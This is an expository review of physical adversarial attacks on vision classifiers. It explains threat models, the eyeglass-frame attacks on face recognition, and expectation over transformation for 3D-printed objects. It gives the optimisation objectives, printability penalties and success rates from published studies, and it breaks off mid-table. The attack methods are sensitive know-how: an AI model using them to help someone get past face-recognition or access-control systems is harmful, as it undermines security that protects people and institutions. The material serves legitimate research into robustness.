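# Physical adversarial examples: stickers, textures and eyeglasses, and the informal threat models behind them

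## What makes an adversarial example physical, and what a threat model states

A physical adversarial example is an object that someone has made or altered so that a computer-vision system, viewing it through a camera, gives it the wrong label. People looking at the object either notice nothing wrong or take what they see for something ordinary. The best-known cases are stickers on traffic signs, printed eyeglass frames and patterned surfaces on 3D-printed objects. The subject belongs to computer security as much as to machine learning, because the success of an attack depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do, and those assumptions are hard to specify for objects in the street.

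The term "adversarial example" has a wide and a narrow definition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use it for any input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, add the condition that the input must still resemble a valid one to a human. The wide definition suits physical objects better because it separates the model's error, which anyone can measure, from the question of what a person would notice, which causes most of the trouble in this field.

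### The attack on pixels

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as panda, gibbon or stop sign. The image is a list of numbers, scaled here to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A colour picture 300 pixels square has 270,000 of them. During training, engineers measure the classifier's errors with a loss $L(f(x), y)$, a number that is large when the true label $y$ gets a low score. They adjust the classifier's internal parameters step by step to reduce the loss, guided by the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes.

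An attacker can run the same calculation on the picture while keeping the parameters fixed. The gradient with respect to the pixels shows whether raising each of the picture's 270,000 numbers would raise the loss, and how fast.

Some limit has to apply, or the attacker could simply swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. The usual limit is an $l_p$ ball: all images whose pixel-wise distance from the original, measured by an $l_p$ norm, is at most a fixed number $\epsilon$. The choice of $p$ is a choice of ruler. Under $l_\infty$ the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, $l_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, and $l_0$ counts the pixels that differ. The standard attack looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage inside the ball:

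$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Attackers rarely find the exact maximum, so they approximate it. The simplest approximation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and takes a single step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. A stronger method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. Both succeed if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs one chosen wrong class, so the attacker lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the true one.

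Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small changes to the way they add up across pixels. Suppose a toy classifier multiplies each pixel of a grey image by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "panda" if the total is above zero. The image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the total for one photograph is 1.2. An attacker changes each pixel by $\epsilon = 0.02$, about five steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, darkening pixels with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 lower it by 2, to −0.8, and the label changes. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.02. In general, the attacker shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels,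 so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

On this account, real networks are close enough to linear for the one-step attack to work. For a simple linear model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a change that leaves the digits easy for people to read. For GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, $\epsilon = 0.007$ was enough to make the network label a panda as a gibbon. The demonstration still works on familiar networks. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a robin that one classifier labels correctly with 98.23% confidence and mislabels after changes of at most 4/255 per pixel.

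### From the file to the object

All of this assumes that the attacker can give the classifier a file. When the classifier gets its images from a camera on a car or above a door, the attacker controls a physical object instead, and the camera creates the file by photographing it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio were the first to test whether adversarial images still work after being photographed, in 2016. They produced adversarial images digitally, with the one-step method and two iterated versions of it, printed them on paper, photographed the prints with a cell phone, and fed the photographs to an Inception classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The classifier still mislabelled a large fraction of the images, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

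A later repetition gives a better idea of how much the paper and the camera undo. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the whole chain as

$$y = f(d(x+\delta))$$

where $d$ stands for everything that happens to the image between the attacker's file and the classifier: the printer's inaccurate colours, the lens and sensor, the cropping of the photograph. They printed six ImageNet pictures on an office laser printer, photographed the sheets by hand with a phone, corrected the perspective by software and gave the crops to ResNet-50, a standard classifier. It labelled five of the six unaltered pictures correctly, both from the file and from the photograph. They then ran PGD in two ways. An ordinary run ignores $d$ and attacks the file. In the alternative run the experimenters printed and photographed the picture at every step,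 computed the loss on the photograph, and used its gradient as if the photograph and the file differed only by a constant. The reasoning is that brightening a pixel in the file also brightens the matching spot in the photograph, so the direction of each step is right even where its size is wrong.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary attack, from the file | Ordinary attack, from the photograph | Print-and-photograph attack, from the photograph |
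|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 of 6 correct | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8/255 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The ordinary attack therefore stopped working on about half of the pictures once they were printed, while an attack that accounted for printing worked on them again. With only six pictures, one picture changes a score by 17 percentage points, but the pattern agrees with the 2016 experiment. Xu and colleagues also name the printer as the main obstacle in their set-up.

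A flat sheet that software has straightened and cropped is still an easy case. With a solid object, $d$ changes every time the camera or the sun moves. A sign that spans 300 pixels at three metres spans about 30 at thirty metres, too few to show the fine detail of a pattern. The attacker does not choose the background, cannot print every colour, and has to settle on one pattern before knowing the camera's viewing angle. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites an early claim that the changing conditions in a moving car make adversarial examples no concern for its object detector. The work on road signs was partly a response to that claim.

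Success is also measured in different units for physical objects. Guo and colleagues define the attack success rate as the percentage of adversarial examples that cause the intended error, which is simple when each example is one file. For an object, the term is used for the share of either video frames or whole trials in which the attack achieves its goal. A sticker that works in 80% of frames is a different finding from one that works on 80% of signs.

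Most physical attacks deal with these difficulties by dropping the requirement that the perturbation be small. They confine the change to part of the scene and let the optimisation choose any colours within it. The simplest form is a patch, a bounded region of the image in which the attacker may set every pixel freely. Strong patterns survive the camera better, but they are also easy to see. Xu and colleagues dispute that attackers need to make this concession. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they restricted a patch to changes of at most 8/255 and still cut an object detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 43.29% to 4.22%. That test involved no printing, however, and the founding cases all rely on visible changes, so their designers had to define what the attacker may do in some other way.

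### What a threat model states

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. The goal may be to cause any error or one particular error. For example, someone who writes a malicious program wants a detector to pass it as harmless, and gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program as malicious. The attacker's knowledge ranges from the black-box case, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, to the white-box case, in which the attacker computes the attack with full knowledge of the model's structure and parameters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises defenders to assume the white-box case. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a small, replaceable secret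 such as a key.

The permitted actions determine what the attacker can put in front of the model. Write $S(x)$ for the admissible set, meaning all the altered inputs that the threat model lets the attacker make from the original $x$. In the standard digital attack, $S(x)$ is the $l_p$ ball. One common measure of robustness is then the average, over ordinary inputs, of the worst loss the attacker can cause:

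$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

The formula has no value until $S(x)$ is specified. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues argue that a scientific claim must be refutable by experiment, and that without a threat model, a claim to have built a robust classifier is often either trivial or impossible to refute. It is trivial to refute if the attacker may do anything, including flipping bits in the network's stored parameters or changing a picture so much that its true label changes. It is impossible to refute if the defender may respond to each successful attack by deciding afterwards that the attacker went too far. Stating a limit in advance prevents both problems. If defenders claim robustness to changes of $l_2$ norm up to 1.5, one misclassified image within that limit refutes the claim. A misclassified image outside the limit, however small its change is by another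 measure, may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

Carlini and colleagues concede that limiting perturbations to an $l_p$ ball is a poor match for real threats. They defend such limits as well-defined, and add that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. This is the main argument for working with $l_p$ balls, but a model that withstands attacks inside the ball may still fail against a realistic attacker.

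### Five kinds of constraint

Gilmer and colleagues examine what a realistic attacker may do. They sort permitted actions into five kinds, according to whether the attacker must start from a given input and what must remain true of the result.

The strictest kind is the indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only in ways that no human could detect when comparing it with the original. The panda with its $\epsilon$ of 0.007 is the textbook illustration. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to follow this rule and found no compelling one. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, which gives them time and deniability, but they can try a more obvious change if a subtle one fails.

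With a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker again starts from a given input and may alter it as visibly as he likes, so long as it still shows the same thing. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. He can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen. His viewers will notice the changes but won't mind, because they also want the stream to get past the filter.

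When an input only has to be non-suspicious, the attacker has no starting input to modify and may present anything that would look real to a human. Suppose a group of people banned from a building want to get any one of them past a face-recognition camera while guards watch the entrance. The guards do not know the banned faces, but they stop anyone who behaves oddly or covers up. The group may use any disguise that looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face, however much it changes the wearer's appearance.

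A content-constrained input must keep a certain payload, meaning its content or function. A spammer can write the message from scratch, in any wording or as an image, as long as it still delivers the advertisement. Malware must still work after its author disguises it.

The last case is the unconstrained input. For example, a thief alone with a stolen smartphone that unlocks by face recognition can hold up a mask, a photograph or a meaningless pattern, because nobody else is there to find it strange.

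This scheme treats limits on manufacture separately, and they can accompany any of the five kinds. For example, a person must be able to make and wear a mask whether or not a guard is watching. The founding physical attacks combine such limits with inconspicuous changes, which bystanders may notice but do not recognise as an attack. These attacks are therefore closest to the content-preserving and non-suspicious kinds, and far from the indistinguishable perturbation that the $l_p$ ball was meant to capture.

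### What a computer can check and what needs a person

Checking whether an image lies in an $l_p$ ball takes only arithmetic. For a colour picture 300 pixels square under $l_\infty$, a computer subtracts 270,000 pairs of numbers and compares the largest difference with $\epsilon$, so any two laboratories will get the same answer. Finding the worst image in the ball, however, is NP-hard in general, which means that computer scientists know no efficient method for it.

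Some constraints stated in words are nearly as easy to check. For example, one can run a disguised piece of malware to see whether it still works. Constraints that refer to a human observer are harder to check. Gilmer and colleagues write that "there is no obvious function" to decide whether a change has preserved an image's content, and the $l_p$ norm is a weak proxy for human judgement. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images the $l_p$ distance is large. Of two images at the same $l_2$ distance from an original, one can look almost identical to it and the other badly damaged.

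They also showed that the mismatch can leave a defended model vulnerable. They attacked the leading defence of the time for images of handwritten digits, a model trained to withstand $l_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3, by altering only background pixels well clear of the pen strokes. Every digit stayed legible, but the model's accuracy under this attack was 0%. In a simpler attack that used no knowledge of the model, they drew a straight line at a random angle across each image and typically found an error within six tries.

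A threat model is informal when its permitted actions are described in words or settled by human judgement. An example is the condition that an altered stop sign should look like ordinary graffiti. A person has to look at the sign to judge this, because pixel differences cannot settle it. The verdict may depend on how long they look and whether they have any reason to search for something wrong.

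## Printed eyeglasses and the limits of what can be made and worn

Later physical attacks on face recognition followed the example of a 2016 experiment with printed eyeglasses. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) computed coloured patterns for the front of eyeglass frames, printed them on glossy photo paper for about 22 US cents each, stuck them onto real glasses and wore them in front of a camera. Networks that had identified the wearers correctly without the glasses usually misidentified them as someone else with the glasses on.

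The attack had to be physically realisable, meaning that the attacker changes only her own appearance, never the image file. It also had to be inconspicuous, so that people standing nearby or watching the camera feed would not notice it. A mask could also hide her identity, but ordinary-looking glasses let her blame the software if anyone asks why it failed to recognise her.

Several earlier disguises had worked against cameras. One designer used makeup and hairstyles to hide faces from detection software, and another group built glasses with lights that spoil the camera's image. Sharif and colleagues consider both conspicuous to bystanders.

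The paper distinguishes two goals, dodging and impersonation. In dodging, the attacker wants the system to identify her as anyone but herself, as a shopper might if she objects to being tracked by shops. In impersonation, she wants it to identify her as a specific person, such as the owner of a laptop that unlocks by face. Impersonation is therefore a targeted attack and is usually harder than dodging. For both goals, the main experiments assume a white-box attacker who cannot tamper with the network's training.

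### From a photograph to a printable pattern

A face-recognition network of this kind is a classifier whose classes are people. Write $f_c(x)$ for its output for person $c$, given photograph $x$. The loss for that person is

$$L(f(x), c) = -\log \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

where the sum runs over everyone the network knows. To impersonate a target $t$, the attacker chooses the change $\delta$ to lower $L(f(x+\delta), t)$. To dodge, she raises $L(f(x+\delta), c)$, with $c$ standing for herself. Either way she follows the gradient in small steps.

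Sharif and colleagues first ran this attack on image files and let it alter the whole face. It succeeded every time, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale. No one could tint a human face that precisely, and such a small change would not survive printing either. When they printed a perturbation and scanned it back in, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times the size of the change.

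They therefore confined the change to the front of a pair of glasses. The frames have a fixed shape, modelled on "geek" frames, which acts as a mask, so the attack is a glasses-shaped patch. After the face is aligned and the picture resized to 224 by 224 pixels, the frames cover about 6.5% of it, or about 3,260 of 50,176 pixels. The program starts with frames in a solid colour such as yellow. At each step it also randomly shifts the frames by up to three pixels and rotates them by up to four degrees, because real glasses move on the face.

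A pattern that fools the network in one photograph may fail in the next, when the wearer's expression or head position has changed. So the attacker takes a set $X$ of photographs of herself and looks for one pattern that works on all of them, by adding up the losses:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{x \in X} L(f(x+\delta),\, t)$$

A second term keeps the pattern smooth. Neighbouring pixels in photographs of real things usually have similar colours, and cameras are bad at capturing extreme differences between adjacent pixels. Smoothness therefore helps the pattern both to look natural and to survive the camera. Its measure is total variation:

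$$TV(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i+1,j})^2 + (\delta_{i,j}-\delta_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Here $\delta_{i,j}$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$. A pixel that differs by 0.3 from the one below it and by 0.4 from the one to its right adds 0.5 to the total, while an area of uniform colour adds nothing.

The third term deals with the printer, which cannot produce every colour that a file can specify. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette that sampled a fifth of all colours, photographed it, and reduced the colours in the photograph to a representative set $P$ of 30. The non-printability score of a pixel with colour $\hat p$ is the product of its distances to all of them:

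$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat p - p|$$

Suppose $P$ holds only two colours, a dull red at (0.8, 0, 0) and black at (0, 0, 0), where the three numbers give the amounts of red, green and blue. If the attack uses a bright red at (1, 0, 0), its distance is 0.2 from the dull red and 1 from black, so its score is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A slightly darker red at (0.9, 0, 0) scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the dull red itself scores 0 × 0.8 = 0. Because the formula multiplies the distances, a match with any one printable colour brings the score to zero. If the formula added them instead, the dull red would score 0 + 0.8 = 0.8, the same as an unprintable red halfway between it and black.

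The score of a whole pattern is the sum over its pixels, and the full problem for an impersonator is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{x \in X} L(f(x+\delta),\, t) \;+\; \kappa_1\, TV(\delta) \;+\; \kappa_2\, NPS(\delta)$$

with $\kappa_1 = 0.15$ and $\kappa_2 = 0.25$, values that worked in practice. For dodging, the first term becomes the negative of the loss for the wearer's own identity. Smoothness and printability enter only as penalties, so the optimisation may accept a rough or unprintable spot if it fools the network well enough. Only the outline of the frames is a strict limit.

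Printers also distort the colours they can produce, so for each pixel the attackers sent the printer whichever colour would come out closest to the one they wanted. The whole calculation, up to 300 steps on about 30 photographs, took about 4.4 hours on a laptop.

### Three wearers in a room without windows

Sharif and colleagues attacked three networks. The first was an existing 39-layer network, trained on about 2.6 million photographs to recognise 2,622 celebrities. It could not identify the people who would wear the glasses in live tests, so it could not be used to test whether they evaded recognition. For those tests, the researchers kept its first 37 layers and trained new final layers on about 40 photographs per person. One of the resulting networks recognised ten people (five celebrities and five people from the laboratory), and the other recognised 143 (140 celebrities and the paper's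 first three authors). The two networks correctly identified 97.43% and 96.75%, respectively, of photographs held back from training.

When the attacks changed only the frames in image files, every dodging attempt succeeded on all three networks. Every impersonation attempt succeeded on the two smaller networks. On the network that recognizes 2,622 people, 91.67% of impersonation attempts succeeded, perhaps because other people's classes lie between some attackers and their targets.

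The first three authors then wore the printed frames. Each posed for five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs. One session, without frames, supplied the set $X$, and the other four each covered one combination of goal and network. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room with no exterior windows, and kept a neutral expression while moving their heads slightly. The impersonation targets were chosen at random. The last column of the results below counts only photographs in which the target's probability passed a minimum threshold.

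| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | First author (larger frames) | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 10 people | Second author | 97.22% | First author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 143 people | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |
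| 143 people | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked in at least 80% of photographs for every wearer, but the first author reached 80% only with larger frames. With the standard frames, none of his photographs fooled the ten-person network. He was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photographs, so the network may have learned to associate glasses with him. The larger frames covered 10% of the image and, as Sharif and colleagues acknowledge, were easier to notice.

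Success rates for impersonation varied much more. Each wearer had one target per network, so it is unclear from the data whether the wearer, the target or the pairing caused the two low rates, both near 16%. A rate of 16% might be enough against a door that allows unlimited attempts, but not against one that locks after three. When Sharif and colleagues set the acceptance threshold at 0.85 for the ten-person network and 0.90 for the larger one, both low rates fell to zero, while each network still accepted about 92% of legitimate users and almost no ordinary impostors.

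They also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service whose internal workings they could not see. For each picture, it returned only the three most likely names, with confidence scores. They trained it on the same ten people and searched with a swarm of 25 candidate pairs of glasses, moving each towards the best found so far. If the target's name was not among the three, they aimed for an intermediate person first. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, with average query counts ranging from 25 to 134. Dodging was so easy that randomly coloured glasses worked immediately on several images. These tests used only image files, not people wearing the glasses.

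Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled light and distance in the physical trials, which is realistic for a camera inside an office building but not for one on a street. They also call inconspicuousness subjective and write that only a study with human participants could measure it adequately. They had not run one in 2016, so the evidence that the frames were inconspicuous was their own opinion.

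### Learning the look from real designs

The same four researchers then tried to set rules for what makes glasses inconspicuous, and largely failed. They adjusted solid colours gradually until the attack worked, and they generated symmetric or repeating patterns. But real glasses often have neither symmetry nor repetition, and many of the patterns did not fool the network. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019, first posted in 2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues dropped the rules and trained a network on examples instead.

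The method builds on generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. A discriminator $D$ scores images from 0 to 1 according to how likely they are to come from a collection of real ones. The generator improves by producing images that get high scores. Sharif and colleagues added the face recogniser $F$, which stays unchanged, and trained the generator on both tasks together:

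$$\min_G\; \sum_z \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big) \;-\; \kappa \sum_z A\big(F(x + G(z))\big)$$

The first term falls as the discriminator's score for the generated frames rises. The function $A$ measures how well the frames fool the recogniser once the program has placed them on a photograph $x$ of the attacker. For impersonation, $A$ is the probability the recogniser assigns to the target minus the combined probability it assigns to everyone else, so a photograph that gets 0.7 for the target and 0.3 for all the others scores 0.4. For dodging, $A$ is everyone else's combined probability minus the wearer's own. The constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between realism and fooling the recogniser, and in practice the researchers gave fooling the recogniser three times the weight. They stopped training as soon as the attack worked, or after at most one pass through the data, because longer runs produced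 conspicuous frames.

Which eyeglass designs count as real depends on the images collected. The team ran 430 image searches for eyeglasses, with added words for colours, trends and brands, and retrieved 26,520 pictures. An automatic filter removed pictures of cups, logos and glasses on models' faces, which left 8,340. A program then copied the colours and texture of each pair onto one fixed frame shape twice, making 16,680 training images, and replaced any colour the printer couldn't produce with the nearest one it could. The printed glasses now had to resemble designs found on sale, but only in colour and texture.

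For the new trials, the team trained ten-person and 143-person recognisers on each of two network designs, VGG and the smaller OpenFace. They also tested ordinary frames, a control that the 2016 sessions had lacked. Frames from a generator that had not yet been trained to attack caused misidentification in 7.81% of tests on the ten-person VGG network and 26.87% on the 143-person one, so some of the dodging in 2016 may have come simply from wearing large glasses. Training the networks on faces with such frames cut the rate to below 5% for VGG, though it stayed at 14% and 22% for OpenFace. The attacks described below were made on these retrained networks.

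The same three authors wore the glasses, this time 3D-printed frames with the pattern stuck to the front. For each attack, they sampled 48 patterns from the generator, printed the one that worked best on image files, and filmed the wearer moving their head up and down, left and right, and in a circle. Dodging succeeded in 81% to 100% of the video stills, with a mean of 97%. The 2016 method, repeated under the same conditions, averaged 67% and failed completely on three of the four networks for the first author, who had needed larger frames in 2016.

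Impersonation succeeded in an average of 68% of stills, compared with 31% for the 2016 method, but individual results ranged from 3% to 100%. The average also excludes failed attempts, after which the wearer tried another random target. These attempts failed mainly because the pattern needed colours too extreme to print. The team tried 22 targets to get 12 results, and it reports the 2016 method's rates for the 12 targets that the new method had settled on. The comparison therefore somewhat overstates the new method's advantage.

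Lighting affected how well the glasses worked. Sharif and colleagues measured how the printed colours change with brightness and accounted for this in the training. Dodging success then averaged 96% in light ranging from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. Without this step, the first author's average fell from 88% to 40%. The glasses also worked less well against networks they were not made for. Of the stills that dodged an OpenFace network, only 20% to 28% also fooled the VGG network of the same size. Of those that dodged a VGG network, 44% to 52% also fooled its OpenFace counterpart.

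### What became a formula and what stayed in words

| Requirement | 2016 attack | 2019 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the glasses | Fixed mask | Fixed mask |
| Work as the head moves | Loss summed over photographs, random shifts | Several photographs, with the frames fitted to each head position |
| Work as the light changes | None; controlled room | Measured model of each colour under different light |
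| Use printable colours | Non-printability score | Training images limited to printable colours |
| Look like ordinary glasses | Total variation, in part | Discriminator's score |
| Nobody notices an attack | Words only | Words only |

Printability was easy to put into a formula because it can be measured with an instrument. To find out whether a printer can make a certain red, one can print it and measure the result.

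Total variation is a much poorer measure of whether the glasses look ordinary, since a pattern can be smooth and still garish. The discriminator's score is a better proxy, but it is based on pictures of a single frame shape with no face behind it, so it cannot measure whether a pattern looks odd on a particular person or out of place in a particular office. Neither version has a formula for the original requirement that nobody present notices an attack, and in 2019 the team asked online participants about part of this instead.

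Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) find the same weakness in physical methods generally in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of 112 ways to hide a person's identity from face recognition. They write that measures based on area or total variation capture too little of the social drawbacks of wearing such things in public. Even designs meant to be inconspicuous are supported largely by argument and seldom by measurement.

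### Later tests of worn accessories

Wei and colleagues discuss only the two attacks described above under eyeglasses. Other designers turned to hat stickers, adversarial medical bandages and patterned face masks. COVID-19 made the masks plausible, because a covered face that might have drawn a guard's attention in 2019 was unremarkable a year later. An attacker limited to ordinary-looking things could now put a pattern over a large new area, even though the recognisers had not changed. Another group 3D-printed textured surfaces that attach directly to the face. In physical tests, these got past four commercial services for detecting fake faces, two phone systems and two access-control systems.

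The 2016 and 2019 trials gave the attacker full knowledge of the network. In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues measured how much that knowledge helps. They digitally added adversarial glasses to photographs and attacked five networks, all trained on the same 100 people. With full knowledge, dodging succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases. An attacker who knew neither the network's structure nor its training data had to design the glasses on substitute networks, and succeeded in 3% to 23% of cases. Knowing only the structure raised the success rate to between 26% and 90%, while knowing only the training data made little difference.

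The low figures apply to systems that choose from a fixed list of people. Many systems instead compare two photographs and decide whether they show the same person. To dodge such a system, the attacker only has to push the similarity score below a threshold. Tong and colleagues tested two such systems with glasses designed without knowledge of the systems, and the glasses succeeded in 79% of cases against one and 54% against the other.

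More recent work has concentrated on attackers without inside knowledge. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a physical patch designed without access to the recogniser's parameters. In most of its video examples, the recogniser scored the person as more similar to unrelated faces than to his or her own. The patch also worked on a second network that was not used to design it. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites evidence that current systems are also highly vulnerable to attacks with T-shirts.

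Some face-recognition cameras work in near-infrared light, which people cannot see. An attacker therefore has to fool the camera in near-infrared without looking unusual to bystanders. Printed glasses for attacking such cameras already exist, but they look conspicuous in visible light, according to *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025).

The trial with the most wearers used paint, partly because good adversarial glasses are hard for ordinary people to reproduce. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a single pattern of stripes or chevrons that would work on any face. They painted three patterns in turn on each of 20 volunteers, took 1,120 photographs and ran them through ten networks. Average accuracy was 99.5% on bare faces, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the best optimised pattern,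 although five of the networks stayed above 90% with that last pattern. The same pattern had cut average accuracy to 26.2% in a simulation where an image generator applied the paint.

These results are far weaker than those of the eyeglass trials, but the task was harder, since one pattern had to work on every face and nine of the ten networks were not used to design it. Coloured chevrons across the face also do little to meet the requirement that the attack go unnoticed. Borsukiewicz and colleagues mainly intend the pattern for protests and public demonstrations. Several volunteers could not unlock their own phones while wearing the paint. The researchers suspect that phones require a closer match than the networks in their experiment did.

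## Textures on 3D objects and the range of viewing conditions

The eyeglass attacks only had to work on a face turned roughly towards the camera. A solid object is harder for the attacker because people can turn it over or carry it into another room, and a pattern that fools a classifier from the left may be out of sight from the right. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) showed in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that a single surface pattern can still work from most directions. They 3D-printed a turtle in colour, and a standard classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different angles.

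Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises the pattern for an average over many simulated views. The attacker chooses which views to include, and that choice is much of the reason a figure like 82% is hard to interpret.

### One texture, many views

A texture is a flat image that a program wraps round a 3D shape, much as a label wraps round a can. The attacker chooses the texture $x'$, but the classifier receives a picture $t(x')$ of the object, where $t$ stands for one combination of pose, light and camera effects. Xu and colleagues wrote everything between the attacker's file and the classifier as a single step $d$. EOT replaces that step with a distribution $T$ of possible steps, from which a program draws $t$ at random. The attacker then looks for the texture that solves

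$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^*\mid t(x')\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\big\|LAB(t(x')) - LAB(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original texture, $y^*$ is the target class, and $P(y^*\mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the classifier gives the target class for one picture. $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}$ is the average over pictures drawn from $T$.

The second term penalises visible change but, like the smoothness term for the glasses, does not strictly limit it. The function $LAB$ converts a picture's colours into LAB space, where equal distances between colours look roughly equally different to people. The program compares the two rendered pictures rather than the two textures, because the pictures show what an observer would see. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for each unit of colour distance.

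Suppose $T$ contains two equally likely views, front and back. Texture A gives "rifle" a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the back, while texture B gives it 0.45 from each side. EOT averages the logarithms of these probabilities, which gives A a score of (−0.01 − 4.61)/2 = −2.31 and B a score of −0.80. B scores higher because the logarithm drops steeply near zero, so a view from which the attack fails completely lowers the average sharply. A simple average of the probabilities would favour A, by 0.50 to 0.45. In a 1,000-class classifier, the other 999 classes share the remaining probability, so 0.45 is usually enough to make "rifle" the top label. B would therefore typically fool the classifier from both sides, while A would fool it only from the front.

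The penalty can reverse this result. If B's colours lie 10 LAB units further from the original than A's, B loses 1 point more than A at $\lambda = 0.1$ and still wins. At $\lambda = 0.2$, B loses 2 points more than A, and A wins.

No program can average over infinitely many views, so Athalye and colleagues estimated the average at each step from a batch of 40. Computing a new pose is slow, so they reused up to 80% of the previous batch each time. An attacker who uses EOT needs only a 3D model and a renderer, the program that turns the model into pictures. By contrast, the eyeglasses attack required photographs of the wearer, and the road-sign stickers were optimised partly on real photographs.

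### How the gradient reaches the texture

The classifier's gradient shows how to change the pixels of the picture, but the attacker can only change the texture. The calculation therefore has to go back through the renderer. This is easier than it sounds because, with pose, light and all other settings fixed, simple rendering is a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

To colour a picture pixel, the renderer finds the point on the object's surface visible there and looks up the corresponding point in the texture. This point usually falls between texture pixels, so the renderer mixes the nearest ones. If it lies a quarter of the way from texture pixel 1 to texture pixel 2, the picture pixel gets the value $0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2$. These fractions form one row of the matrix $M$, and brighter light scales up the whole row. If the picture pixel shows background, its row contains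 only zeros and $b$ supplies the colour. The operation is linear in the texture because the fractions depend on the object's shape and pose, not on the texture's colours.

By the chain rule, the gradient for the texture is then

$$\nabla_x \log P = M^{\top}\, \nabla_{t(x)} \log P$$

Suppose $\log P$ rises at a rate of 2 as the picture pixel in the example increases. The gradient is then 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 for texture pixel 1 and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 for texture pixel 2. A texture pixel on the far side of the turtle has zero weight in every row of $M$, so its gradient is zero for this pose, and only other poses can lead to a change in it. Each pose has its own $M$ and $b$. Athalye and colleagues recomputed both for each new pose, using an existing renderer that they modified to output the texture coordinates behind every picture pixel.

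### From flat images to printed objects

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" attacked Inception-v3, a standard classifier with 78.0% accuracy on ImageNet, using randomly chosen target classes. The first experiment used 1,000 flat images that had to keep fooling the classifier under rotation, rescaling, shifts, noise and changes in brightness. The second used ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target classes each. The third used two 3D-printed objects, a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso".

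| Test | Views of each item | Correct label, unaltered | Correct label, altered | Target label, altered |
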